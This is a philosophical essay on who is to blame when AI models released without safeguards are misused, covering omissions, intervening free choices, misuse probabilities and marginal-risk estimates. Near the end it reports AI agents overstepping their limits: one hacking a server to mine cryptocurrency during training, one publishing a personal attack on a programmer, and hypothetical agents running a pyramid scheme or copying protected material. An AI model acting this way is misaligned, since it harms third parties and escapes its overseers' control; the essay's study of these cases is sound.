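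A company that hosts an unsafeguarded model is more like the driver than like the man watching the log. Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, suggests holding people responsible for what a machine does when they can adjust its settings and switch it off, and a hosting company can do both. A developer who has published the weights has no such control over the copies people have downloaded. The user is now the driver, and the developer is more like the car's manufacturer.

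The comparison with a brakeless car is imperfect because such a car injures people when its owner drives it normally, whereas a model that never refuses may serve honest users well and endanger others mainly when someone sets out to misuse it. In that respect the model resembles a kitchen knife, which can lack a safeguard without being defective. But making and selling a knife is still an act, as is releasing a model. The developer's best defence is therefore that the model needed no safeguard, rather than that the developer merely failed to act.

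### Rachels's bathtub and two replies

Even if a developer could present the release as an omission, they would gain little by it if James Rachels was right about omissions. His *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) attacked the American Medical Association's policy, which allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but never to kill one. His best-known argument is the pair of drownings mentioned earlier. Both men stand to inherit if their cousins die. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones only watches his own cousin drown, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary.

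Rachels asks us to imagine Jones pleading that he only let the boy die. If letting someone die were less bad in itself than killing, the plea should carry some weight, but Rachels thinks it carries none. He argues that people think killing is worse because most killings they hear about are terrible crimes, while most cases of letting die involve humane doctors, so they mistake a difference in motive for a difference between the acts.

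Shelly Kagan, who has his own doubts about the distinction, objects to generalizing from this pair of cases to all others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan thinks the argument treats each morally relevant factor as adding a separate amount to an act's wrongness, so that a factor that makes no difference in one pair can't make a difference in any. But someone could construct another well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and the same reasoning would then lead to the opposite conclusion.

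Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, replies that anyone can raise this objection against any pair of examples. Both drownings happen in bathrooms, and nobody supposes that Rachels's conclusion holds only there. Someone who says that the distinction matters in some cases but not in others must explain why. That demand is fair, and it applies to developers too. A developer who admits that Jones is as bad as Smith, but claims that omitting a safeguard is less serious than deleting one, must explain what makes software different.

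In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Kamm denies that the two cases are morally alike. She supposes that the child can still be saved, but only at a great loss to the person in the bathroom. She thinks it would be right to make someone who had tried to drown the child bear a loss as great as the one they had threatened to inflict, but wrong to demand so much of someone who had only failed to help. People who find the two drownings equally shocking may still accept this, because her claim is about what each person owes, not how wicked each one is.

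Norcross, answering a later version of Kamm's argument, does not share the judgments it rests on. But Kamm herself holds that failing to help can show a worse character than doing harm, as when one person lets another die for money and someone else runs over a pedestrian while rushing to save five friends. So even if her argument is right, developers can't conclude that they deserve little blame just because they merely omitted a safeguard.

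### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers, Ines and Omar, publish identical models with the same motives and knowledge of the risks. Ines trained her model to refuse harmful requests and then undid that training just before release, while Omar never trained his to refuse them.

Rachels would see no moral difference between Ines and Omar. Kamm disagrees about the bathtub case, but her view seems to support the same verdict here. She holds that people who stop giving aid, like those who never start, deprive others only of what their own aid would have provided. An intruder who cuts off someone else's aid takes something the victim had independently of the intruder. Ines deleted her own work, whereas a modifier who strips safeguards from another developer's model is in the intruder's position. McMahan's test also supports judging Ines leniently, because her refusals had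 not begun to protect anyone when she deleted them. In any case, she and Omar did the same thing when they published their models.

Ines and Omar may still have different excuses. Ines can't say that refusal training was beyond her means or that it never occurred to her, since she had it working and keeping it would have required nothing more of her. Omar might have been able to say either if the example had not given him the same knowledge as Ines. Real developers' knowledge and motives are harder to establish, and a deletion is useful evidence of both. It does not always count against the developer. Someone who deleted the training because it made the model refuse ordinary medical questions may have thought harder about safeguards than someone who never considered them.

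### When a missing safeguard counts as a failure

A developer leaves countless things undone, and most of these are not failings. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argues that not doing something counts as an omission only if some "norm, standard, or ideal" calls for doing it. Nelkin and Rickless's *Omissions*, a review of his 2014 book, describes his main example, in which he promises his wife to buy milk on the way home and forgets. Thousands of other drivers also did not buy her milk, but this was not an omission on their part because they had not promised to.

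Clarke holds that people are responsible for an omission if they freely omit to act. They can then also be responsible for its results, meaning roughly what would not have happened if they had done as they should. Anyone judging the release of a model without a safeguard therefore has to ask first whether some standard called for the safeguard, and then whether it would have prevented the harm. Nelkin and Rickless point out that Clarke does not settle which norms count, which leaves the first question vague. For an AI model, the relevant norms could come from several sources.

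One basis for judging a safeguard that was never added is the duty of care that comes with making something and releasing it. Kamm distinguishes help that nobody owes, help that a person owes without any agreement, and help that a person owes under a contract. A developer has no agreement with the strangers whom a user may defraud, so any duty to protect them must be of the second kind. The reason for such a duty is that the developer, not the strangers, chose to create the risk.

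Woollard gives a reason to think such a duty can be quite demanding. People need to be free to let some harms happen, mainly because their bodies would otherwise be at everyone else's disposal. Their freedom to withhold their other belongings is much weaker. Woollard considers an empty driverless car that could prevent a fatal crash by intervening. If everyone agreed that intervening was permissible, and it carried no legal risk and was not too hard to build in, requiring makers to design cars that minimise traffic deaths would not be too demanding. They have to program the car to respond to such situations in some way, and programming it to intervene need not be harder than programming it to hold back. By the same argument, a developer already training a chatbot to answer requests has to decide how it will respond to harmful ones, and training it to refuse them may add little work.

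The importance of cost also depends on whether releasing the model counts as doing harm or as failing to prevent it. Kamm says the duty not to kill may require someone to take a very dangerous road to avoid running a person over, whereas the duty to rescue may lapse if the only road to the victim is that dangerous. So if publishing a model without safeguards is a way of doing harm, the expense of safeguards is a weak excuse. A developer who can't afford them can usually avoid the harm by not publishing, and the loss to weigh is then whatever the developer and honest users would have gained.

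Developers have a stronger duty when they know about a danger that outsiders don't. If a team tests its model and finds that it helps with dangerous viruses, nobody else can act on that finding before the release. But a duty that depended only on what developers knew would reward them for not testing, so it must also cover negligence, meaning their failure to learn some of what they ought to have found out.

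Common practice is the least reliable guide. Clarke suggests that the standard of attention that applies to a person depends partly on how often that person has met it in the past. Nelkin and Rickless respond with the example of Keisha, who has a good memory but has seldom used it. Excusing her because her own poor record had lowered the standard would be odd. The same can be true of an industry. Only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards, but this shows what their developers usually do, which may be much less than they could. Common practice is better evidence against a developer who does less than others than it is in defense of one who does the same. If most companies train their chatbots to refuse, a company of similar means can hardly claim that doing so is impractical.

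### Conventions that do not yet exist

Even with these sources, it can be unclear which of several parties should have added a safeguard. Woollard explains why this happens with new machines. After a century of ordinary cars, people know without thinking that when a car runs someone over, its driver has usually done harm. A driverless car has nobody in quite that position. Whether someone has done harm or merely allowed it then depends on how we understand the car's behaviour, what kinds of driverless car companies build, and what burdens and responsibilities makers and owners must accept before putting one on the road. Woollard thinks that existing moral concepts may not settle all of this, and that people may have to agree on new conventions, which would then be morally binding.

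Some conventions would still be unacceptable. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car can't swerve, and if it stops, the passenger will die. It must still stop, just as a human driver must, and Woollard calls any ethics that let it drive on "utterly implausible". The pedestrian has a claim against being run over, whatever the makers of driverless cars have agreed.

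Conventions could reasonably settle whether an AI model's developer or the company hosting it adds a particular safeguard. Until they do, a developer who honestly expected the host to filter the output has some excuse. But no convention could excuse everyone from protecting the people a dangerous model puts at risk. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to download also can't count on a host to filter the output, because many users will run the model on their own machines. Unsettled conventions are therefore a better excuse for developers who supply hosting companies than for those who publish to everyone.

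### Safeguards that others could strip out

Apertus's developers argue that refusals offer no assurance once a model's weights are public. Another developer might conclude that adding refusals is pointless and that developers therefore deserve no blame for leaving them out.

Sartorio's work gives this objection its best support. She argues that an omission can't cause something that would have happened anyway, though an action can. In one of her cases, a man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks in the water would have stopped him. He is to blame for not trying, but not responsible for the death. In another, an assassin is about to shoot someone behind a bulletproof shield, and a second man takes the shield away. If he hadn't, somebody else would have. Sartorio thinks he still causes the death because he helped the threat reach the victim, whereas the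 man on the beach did nothing to stop the drowning.

If a determined fraudster would have removed any refusals within the hour, then by Sartorio's principle the lack of refusals did not cause that fraud. She is less sure that the principle holds when a person could have stopped the actual threat but another threat would have replaced it, as a copy with its refusals removed would here. More importantly, the principle covers only omissions, and the developer also acted by publishing the model.

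Awkwardly, this means that a developer who added refusals that somebody then stripped out also contributed to the fraud, since they too published the model the fraudster used. They contributed even though they took a precaution that the other developer did not. Sartorio similarly separates responsibility for an outcome from judgments of character. In her example, a surgeon carelessly leaves out a standard cut, but the patient's tumour was too deep to remove anyway. The surgeon is not responsible for the death, but may be as bad a doctor as one whose carelessness kills a patient.

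The objection also depends on all users being determined. Some people act on impulse and would give up or reconsider if a model refused. In Sokhansanj's tests, ordinary models complied with only about a fifth of unsafe requests. A safeguard that a skilled attacker can remove may still stop many people who would never try to remove it, and a developer who omits it shares responsibility for what those people do.

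It also matters why the safeguard would have failed. Sartorio imagines a chemical plant that will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. Neither does. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, but she holds both responsible, because otherwise each one's wrongdoing would excuse the other's. If the second button had jammed, the first worker would, by luck, not have been responsible for the explosion. Suppose that stopping a certain kind of fraud takes both refusal training by the developer and a filter run by the host, and neither party adds its safeguard. Neither can use the other's neglect as an excuse. A developer who says that no known method of training would have worked has a better case, because that is more like the jammed button.

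A developer does no wrong by omitting refusals that would stop nobody. But refusals that are easy to remove may still stop casual users, and other precautions may be available against determined ones. Sartorio describes an absent-minded lifeguard who stays on the beach while a child drowns. Jumping in would not have helped, because he would have forgotten the life preserver. She concludes that his failure to jump in was not a cause of the death, but that his failure to jump in with the life preserver arguably was. Similarly, where refusals would not have stopped a determined user, the developer may have failed by not filtering the training data, not restricting access to vetted users, or not keeping the weights private. A developer who knows that refusals are easy to remove therefore has reason to be more cautious about publishing the model.

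### Small research groups and raw models

A university team of three people can't pay for months of adversarial testing. Clarke ties the standard of attention to a person's abilities and situation, and it is reasonable to do the same for expensive safeguards. But a team that can't afford such safeguards can still hold back the weights, or share them only with researchers it knows, which costs little money.

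A small team's model is not always less dangerous than a large company's. A specialised biology tool from a university laboratory may be riskier than a large company's chatbot, and its builders may understand the danger better than anyone. Limited resources can excuse a team for using a cheaper safeguard, or for using none on a model too weak to need one, but they are a poor excuse for releasing a model that the team has good reason to think is dangerous.

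A raw model has been through only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and other developers are meant to train it further before the public uses it. Its original developer can argue that adding refusals is the later developers' job, just as fitting brakes is the carmaker's job and not the engine maker's. This is a good defence when the model goes only to developers who can be expected to add refusals, but a much weaker one when anyone can download the weights. A raw model is awkward to use because it often continues a piece of text when the user wanted an answer, but people with modest skills can get round that.

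Even when the defence holds, it covers only what a later developer can do equally well. The first developer should tell the others that the model has had no refusal training, so that nobody relies on a protection that isn't there. The first developer should also filter the training data, since later developers receive a model that has already learned from that data. How well filtering lasts is disputed, and many raw models may be too weak to need it. But if a raw model could give serious help with a biological weapon, its developer can't excuse unfiltered data by saying that someone else would add safeguards.

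## Weighing the user's own choice to do harm

A releaser who should have kept or added a safeguard can still argue that the user chose to do the harm, a defence that many people find decisive. For example, a model writes fraudulent emails only after a user has decided to defraud someone. The user knows that fraud is wrong and can stop at any point, and the releaser never suggested it. On this view, the user alone is to blame, and blaming the releaser as well treats the user's decision as just another mechanical cause.

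Much of this defence's authority comes from criminal law, which has long had a similar rule. But the reasons for that rule are better reasons to limit punishment than to limit blame.

### The legal rule about free choices

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the rule its classic defence in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. If a roof collapses because somebody weakened it, people trace the collapse to that person's act and are reluctant to trace it further. Hart and Honoré made an exception for instigators who use threats, lies or authority, accepting that they cause what others then do.

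Lawyers usually say that a second person's act breaks the chain of causation if it is "free, deliberate, and informed". Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, illustrates the rule with a man who beats up a gang member and leaves him badly hurt in a dangerous part of the city, where a rival finds him and shoots him dead. In criminal law the attacker has not killed the victim, even if he foresaw the shooting, but a civil court would typically hold him liable for the death. In 1948 an English civil court made a decorator pay for what a thief stole after the decorator left a house unlocked for two hours, much as Maria left her street door open.

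In the case closest to a model release, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the supplier's conviction for manslaughter because the user had made a free and informed choice. But that choice was to risk harm to himself. When a fraudster uses a model without safeguards to take people's savings, the releaser can't appeal to respect for the victims' own decisions, because they didn't choose the risk.

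American lawyers know the rule largely from a 1985 article by Sanford Kadish. In *Accomplice Liability*, Capps (2020) explains it with two examples of theft. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter has committed theft. But if Alice pays Peter to take the wallet while she distracts Violet, Alice is guilty only as Peter's accomplice, because his voluntary act comes between hers and the loss.

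In many American states, an accomplice must have intended to help the crime, though in some it is enough to have known about it. Someone who releases a model merely suspecting that some unknown user will commit fraud is therefore usually not liable. The releaser did not commit the fraud, because the user freely chose to do it, and is not an accomplice without intention or knowledge.

### Why lawyers draw the line there

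One explanation for the rule is that free choices have no causes, so nothing before them can be responsible for what follows. The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects this because people choose for reasons, and reasons are causes too. Simester agrees, but thinks one person's act seldom controls another's decision enough to count as directly causing it. He compares influencing someone's decision to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. You choose where the ball goes in, but too many other forces act on it for you to determine which channel it ends up in.

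Simester recognises that this can't be the whole explanation, because some free choices are easy to predict. He thinks the rule ultimately rests on the principle that nobody should have the power to deliberately make someone else guilty of a crime. In one of his examples, an estate agent lawfully put up a "For Sale" board, and a competitor then added a second board to the same property. Displaying two boards was an offence, and a court convicted the first agent. The House of Lords overturned the conviction because he had no control over what his competitor did.

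This is a good reason to be careful about convictions, which publicly mark a person as a criminal, but Simester says it carries less weight in civil cases. It carries even less in deciding whether someone deserves blame. The estate agent had done nothing wrong when the competitor arrived. A modifier who publishes a model knowing that some users will probably hurt people with it has already taken that risk, and had full control over whether to take it.

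### Blomberg's two killings

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that the rule is false as a claim about morality. He compares two killings. In Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, tracks him down and shoots him, knowing the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him.

In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, though Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he wants Omar to take revenge, and he knows that Mouzone again has a 0.8 probability of dying. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable, but he thinks Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as in Lone Killer.

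His argument starts with what people control directly, such as a decision or the movement of a finger. He holds that someone is responsible for such an act if they do it freely, know what they are doing, understand the act's moral significance, are capable of moral feelings such as guilt and indignation, and act on desires that are their own and not the product of manipulation. They are also blameworthy if the act is wrong and shows ill will or a lack of concern for others.

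Most of what we blame people for is beyond their direct control. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, a passing bird could still stop the bullet. Blomberg therefore adds a principle, adapted from Sartorio, that extends blame from an act to its results. Suppose someone is blameworthy for an act because they intended a certain result and foresaw that the act would probably cause it. If the result then comes about roughly as they expected, they are blameworthy for the result too. A parallel principle extends responsibility in the same way.

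In Lone Killer, Stringer directly controls only the bending of his finger, and in Testimony only the movement of his lips and tongue. In both cases he acts freely, knows what he is doing, wants Mouzone dead and brings about the death by the route he planned. The principle extends blame from the finger movement to the death. It doesn't require that the route be free of other people's choices, so it also extends blame from the words to the death. Blomberg calls Stringer "fully" blameworthy, meaning that he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is also fully blameworthy.

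All this assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who denies this will blame Stringer only for trying to bring about a death. But he tried in both cases, so Omar's free choice still doesn't protect Stringer from blame.

### Objections to the argument

Some philosophers think that if Omar's decision was free, nothing Stringer did could have caused it. Blomberg finds this implausible, because people cause one another's free acts all the time, as when one person asks for directions and another gives them. A cause doesn't have to make its effect inevitable. If Stringer had poisoned Mouzone and Omar had the only antidote, Omar could decide whether the poison killed Mouzone, but if it did, Stringer would have caused the death.

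A critic might instead accept that Stringer is responsible but argue that his responsibility is lesser because it derives from an earlier act. A drunk driver who has lost control of the car is responsible for killing a pedestrian only because of the earlier decision to drink. Blomberg replies that we judge the driver less harshly because he was reckless, not because his responsibility derives from an earlier act. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, we would make no such allowance. This reply answers the critic in Stringer's case, but it also gives a reason to judge most releasers less harshly, since they are more like the ordinary drunk driver.

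Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that people are responsible for a result only if their behaviour was its most reliable cause, and the most reliable cause of the shooting was probably Omar's own intention. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg answers that foresight matters more than reliability, and that reliable causes matter mostly because their effects are easier to foresee. Someone who kills with an elaborate machine, knowing exactly how it will run, is still a murderer, even if the slightest disturbance would have stopped it.

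Blomberg also tests the legal rule itself with a case called Deception, in which Mouzone is innocent and Stringer frames him with false evidence. Most people would blame Stringer for that killing, and an American court could convict him of instigating it. Yet he intends and foresees the same death as in Testimony. Even if the lie makes Omar less blameworthy, Blomberg thinks this doesn't make Stringer more so, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. He allows that the legal rule may still be good policy, because courts often can't tell what somebody like Stringer foresaw.

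### Zimmerman and Gardner on shared blame

Blomberg draws here on Michael Zimmerman, whose 1985 article on intervening agents also rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among those involved. If Zimmerman is right, the defence that only the user is to blame relies on a mistaken inference. The user may be fully to blame, but it doesn't follow that the releaser is blameless.

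Zimmerman has also argued that luck affects what people are to blame for, but not how much they are to blame. Suppose two modifiers publish equally dangerous models in the same state of mind, and a criminal uses only one of the models to commit a crime. On Zimmerman's view, only the unlucky modifier is to blame for the crime, but the two are equally blameworthy. Blomberg thinks the unlucky one deserves more blame, though the lucky one still deserves some.

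Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, keeps more of the distinction between doing a deed and helping with it. Someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death but is not the killer, because causing a death through someone else's killing doesn't count as killing. People answer directly for their own acts and indirectly for what others do with their help. A releaser therefore hasn't committed the user's fraud, but may have to answer for contributing to it.

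This also answers the complaint about dominoes. For Gardner, the payment explains the murder only because the hitman took the money and decided to do the job, so the explanation doesn't reduce him to a mere mechanism. Likewise, we can say that a release led to a fraud without denying that the fraudster chose to commit it.

Gardner holds that helpers are accomplices only if their help contributes causally to the wrongdoing. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the tools help with the break-in, even if the burglar could have managed without them. If a fraudster downloads a model with its safeguards removed but writes every scam email without it, whoever released the model has not contributed to that fraud, though releasing it may still have been reckless.

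Gardner is also inclined to think that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever commits it. But people can usually control their own conduct better than other people's, and stopping someone else tends to be harder and achieve less than refusing to help. That explains why we seldom blame bystanders as accomplices. It does little to excuse releasers, because they can avoid helping without having to find or restrain anybody.

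### Releasers who intend no harm

Stringer wants Mouzone dead, takes active steps to bring it about, and knows Omar well enough to predict what he will do. Most releasers don't want anyone to be hurt and know almost nothing about their users, so Blomberg's argument does not apply to them as it stands. It does apply to a modifier who publishes a model without safeguards in the hope that people will commit crimes with it, even if the modifier knows none of those people. One of Blomberg's real-life examples is publishing a political activist's identity online so that others will attack the activist, and the publisher may never learn who the attackers are.

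Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong is also partly to blame for that wrong, but he doesn't argue the point at length. Kadish (1997) examines it in detail in *Reckless Complicity*, asking why the law normally requires an accomplice to intend the crime.

Kadish imagines a father who gives his son the car keys to fetch petrol, knowing that the son is a learner who drives badly and habitually takes wild risks. The son goes for a joyride and kills someone. The English legal scholar Glanville Williams, discussing a milder version of the case, thought that such a father has in essence only failed to prevent an offence. Kadish replies that the father supplied the means. Both father and son disregarded a serious risk to other people's lives. The father may be less to blame, but that justifies a lighter sentence rather than an acquittal.

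Williams was especially troubled by liability for helping strangers. He thought it absurd to make someone an accomplice merely for being aware that another person, perhaps one they could not identify, might use their help in a crime. Landlords, shopkeepers and telephone companies would all have to worry about what their customers were doing. Kadish grants that the worry has some basis but considers it overstated. One of his counterexamples is a police officer who leaves a gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. The officer has no idea who will pick it up, but few people would accept that as an excuse. The officer differs from the telephone company in creating a much greater danger with much less reason.

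Kadish gives another pair of cases that bears on the releaser's defence. One coach takes a pistol team to practise beside a footpath, and a stray bullet kills a walker. A second coach picks safer ground, but knows that one of the students has threatened a man who regularly goes there, and the student shoots him. Suppose the two coaches took equally large and equally unjustified risks of a death. Someone who looks only at consequences will blame them equally. Someone who thinks murder is worse than accidental death may blame the second coach more, for risking a murder. Kadish sets out both views, and under both the second coach is at least as much to blame as the first, even though the student freely chose to shoot.

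Kadish concludes that the requirement of intention rests mainly on an ethic of individualism, which holds that people aren't responsible for what others do. He regards this ethic as deeply ingrained but hard to justify. He doesn't propose punishing reckless helpers in general, because he thinks America already uses criminal law too much. That reservation doesn't apply to blame, which involves no police or prisons.

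### What many downloads do to the odds

Kadish concedes that other people's choices can help the first person when a harm requires several people in turn to choose to play their part. Each additional person makes the harm less likely, and with enough of them, taking the risk is no longer reckless. But each user of a published model can do harm without the others, so additional users make it more likely that somebody will.

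Suppose that each download has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to serious misuse, independently of the others. The chance that a single download leads to none is 4,999 in 5,000. To find the chance that 10,000 downloads all lead to none, we multiply that fraction by itself 10,000 times, which gives about 14%. The chance of at least one case of serious misuse is therefore about 86%:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.86

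About 8,050 downloads are enough to reach 0.8, the probability that Stringer's words will lead to Mouzone's death.

The rate of 1 in 5,000 is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 downloads falls to about 18%. The result also depends on the downloads being independent. If 1,000 people each downloaded the file ten times, and each person had a 1 in 5,000 chance of misusing it, the chance would again be about 18%. Even at the original rate, a modifier whose model has only 50 downloads faces a risk of about 1%.

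Still, the calculation shows that harm can be as predictable when it depends on thousands of strangers as when it depends on one man whose character is well known. A releaser may be right to think that any given user will almost certainly do nothing wrong, and still have good reason to expect that at least one of them will. The releaser then can't use the excuse that nobody can know what another person will choose. The releaser's link to harm is also less fragile than Stringer's. Mouzone may live if Omar has second thoughts, but if one would-be fraudster backs out, another of the thousands of users may still commit fraud.

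The match in probability doesn't make the releaser as bad as Stringer. Stringer speaks to Omar to get Mouzone killed, and fails if Mouzone survives. A releaser who wanted to help researchers will be relieved if nobody misuses the model. Blomberg's principle requires both intention and foresight, and the calculation establishes only foresight. How much blame releasers deserve for a harm they foresaw but didn't want depends on further questions about intention, and on whether they had a good enough reason to take the risk.

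A high probability of at least one case also doesn't show that a release was reckless. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be almost certain that someone will stab somebody with one of them, and we don't usually blame the company. The expected number of cases is a better guide to the size of the risk. If 1 in 5,000 downloads leads to a case, the expected number is two for 10,000 downloads and twenty for 100,000. The expected harm is ten times as great, but the chance of at least one case rises only from 86% to nearly 100%.

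Blame also depends on what kind of harm a person could foresee. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Blomberg does not blame Stringer for the brutality. By the same reasoning, a modifier who could foresee only petty scams is not to blame in the same way if a user gets the model's help with a poisoning.

### When the model takes the harmful step

An AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, can cause harm that its user did not choose. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through an online job site to register a company and organise meetings. The user discovers this some weeks later and is shocked.

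Krook argues that existing criminal law may leave nobody liable. The user and the developer intended no crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the people it hired are liable only if they knew what they were involved in. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, find a similar gap in civil law. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user, the developer and the company that deployed the system can each argue that the agent acted independently.

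A releaser can't use the familiar defence here, because no user freely chose to do harm. The AI agent's own conduct is a poor substitute for a user's choice, since the legal rule applies to the choices of responsible people. Capps's drone took the wallet without breaking the chain of causation, but Peter had programmed it to steal, whereas nobody wanted a pyramid scheme. The old doctrine of innocent agents raises the same difficulty. Krook describes a man who was convicted of murder after he gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, gave it to their child, who died. The doctrine holds a guilty person responsible for what an innocent one did, but in the pyramid scheme there may be no guilty person.

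Simester's treatment of natural events offers a better approach. In a New Zealand case, a man knocked his victim unconscious and left her on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide came in and drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. The result would probably have been different if he had left her above the mark and a freak wave had reached her. When something other than a free and informed person intervenes, causation depends on whether the intervention was extraordinary. For a model, this means asking whether its releaser should have expected an agent to behave as it did.

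Releasers will find it increasingly hard to say that they could not have expected an agent to break the law. Krook reports that an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which its instructions had not called for. Another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Someone who releases an agent after such reports may not foresee a pyramid scheme in particular, but has been warned that agents sometimes break the law while pursuing ordinary goals. A releaser who intends no harm may therefore still be reckless or negligent. Krook would go further and make users strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge.

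The user in this story may be negligent too, having given the agent a vague instruction and access to money, then ignored it for weeks. But a user with a lawful aim has no reason to remove a model's refusal training, so if the model had been released with that training, it might have led the agent to reject the pyramid scheme. A modifier who had removed the training would bear more responsibility for this crime than for one that a determined fraudster would have committed anyway.

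Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts trace such harms back to people. Courts would examine how the system pursued its goal, what consequences it could predict and what protections it contained, then ask which human decisions explain each of these. If protections were missing, courts would look to whoever removed or failed to add them.

Blaming the AI agent itself would require showing, among other things, that it understands the moral significance of what it does, and Krook considers holding agents responsible unsatisfactory in practice. Even if an agent could deserve blame, its guilt would not excuse the people who recklessly released it, just as a user's guilt does not, if Zimmerman and Blomberg are right that one party's blame does not reduce another's.

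## Estimating what difference the release made

The marginal contribution of a release is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. The chance that somebody will misuse the model isn't enough to estimate this, because some people who misuse it would have done the same harm anyway. Suppose a town would have had 40 frauds this year without a new model and has 43 with it. The release contributed three frauds, even if the fraudsters used the model for all 43.

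A releaser needs a better reason to justify fifty additional frauds than three, so a rough estimate of the added harm is useful before weighing the reasons for release. The estimate also helps test the common excuse that someone else would have released an equivalent model anyway.

### Choosing the comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the method that later work has built on. They define marginal risk as the additional risk that open-weight models pose to society compared with older technology, closed models or another reference point. They were responding to research that showed what people could do with a model but not what they could already do without it. For example, language models can give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

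Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models add risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so even the first step is still often missing.

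Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had free automated tools, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this purpose. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image generators can be adapted to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the adapted model, people without any skill can use it. Many such models run on a phone, where no company can block the request. Some of the group worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the finding about images runs against those companies' interests.

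The right comparison also depends on who is releasing the model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should compare a world with the weights to one without them, including what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Someone who later removes those safeguards should start from a world in which the original is already public, along with any other modified copies that lack them. Removing refusals adds little if the original already helps with a task, but it may add a great deal if the original reliably refuses and nothing equally capable is available without refusals. A company that loosens the filter on a model it hosts should compare the result to the same product with the filter left on.

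### A worked estimate

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year. 2% of the attempts succeed with existing tools, and 5% would succeed with a new model. Another developer is due to release an equivalent model in four months.

Without the new model, the attackers would succeed twice a year, and with it they would succeed five times:

100 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 3 extra cases a year

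After four months, however, the attackers would have had the equivalent model anyway. If only those four months count, the release adds a third as much:

3 × 4/12 = 1 extra case

The hard part is finding the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, from historical rates, past incidents and the judgment of experts in the field, and then estimating what the models add. History can give a fair idea of the 100 attempts and the 2%. The 5% is harder to estimate because nobody has used the model in an attack before its release. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, but researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a real attack.

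The result depends heavily on that guess. If the true success rate with the model is 3%, the release adds one case a year, or a third of a case over the four months. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but people may attempt more attacks if the model means they take less effort. If the success rate stays at 2% but attempts rise from 100 to 250, the release again adds three cases a year. If attempts rise to 250 and the success rate rises to 5%, it adds more than ten.

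The date of the equivalent model is uncertain too. If it is equally likely to appear in four months or not to appear within the year, the expected addition over the first year is two cases, the average of one and three. Some equivalents arrive quickly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5, which came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model can therefore have an equivalent for one kind of misuse and none for another, so the delay has to be estimated separately for each.

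To count as an equivalent, a model must also be one that the same people would find and use. A model that refuses is no substitute for one with its safeguards removed if the user would have given up at the first refusal.

The last step is to multiply the number of extra cases by the harm in each. A successful scam may cost someone their savings, but a successful attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands, so even an average of one extra attack every hundred years may be far too many.

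### When the comparison keeps moving

Large AI companies now use marginal risk in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger worth covering. Under its policy, Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information already available, including other developers' open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate.

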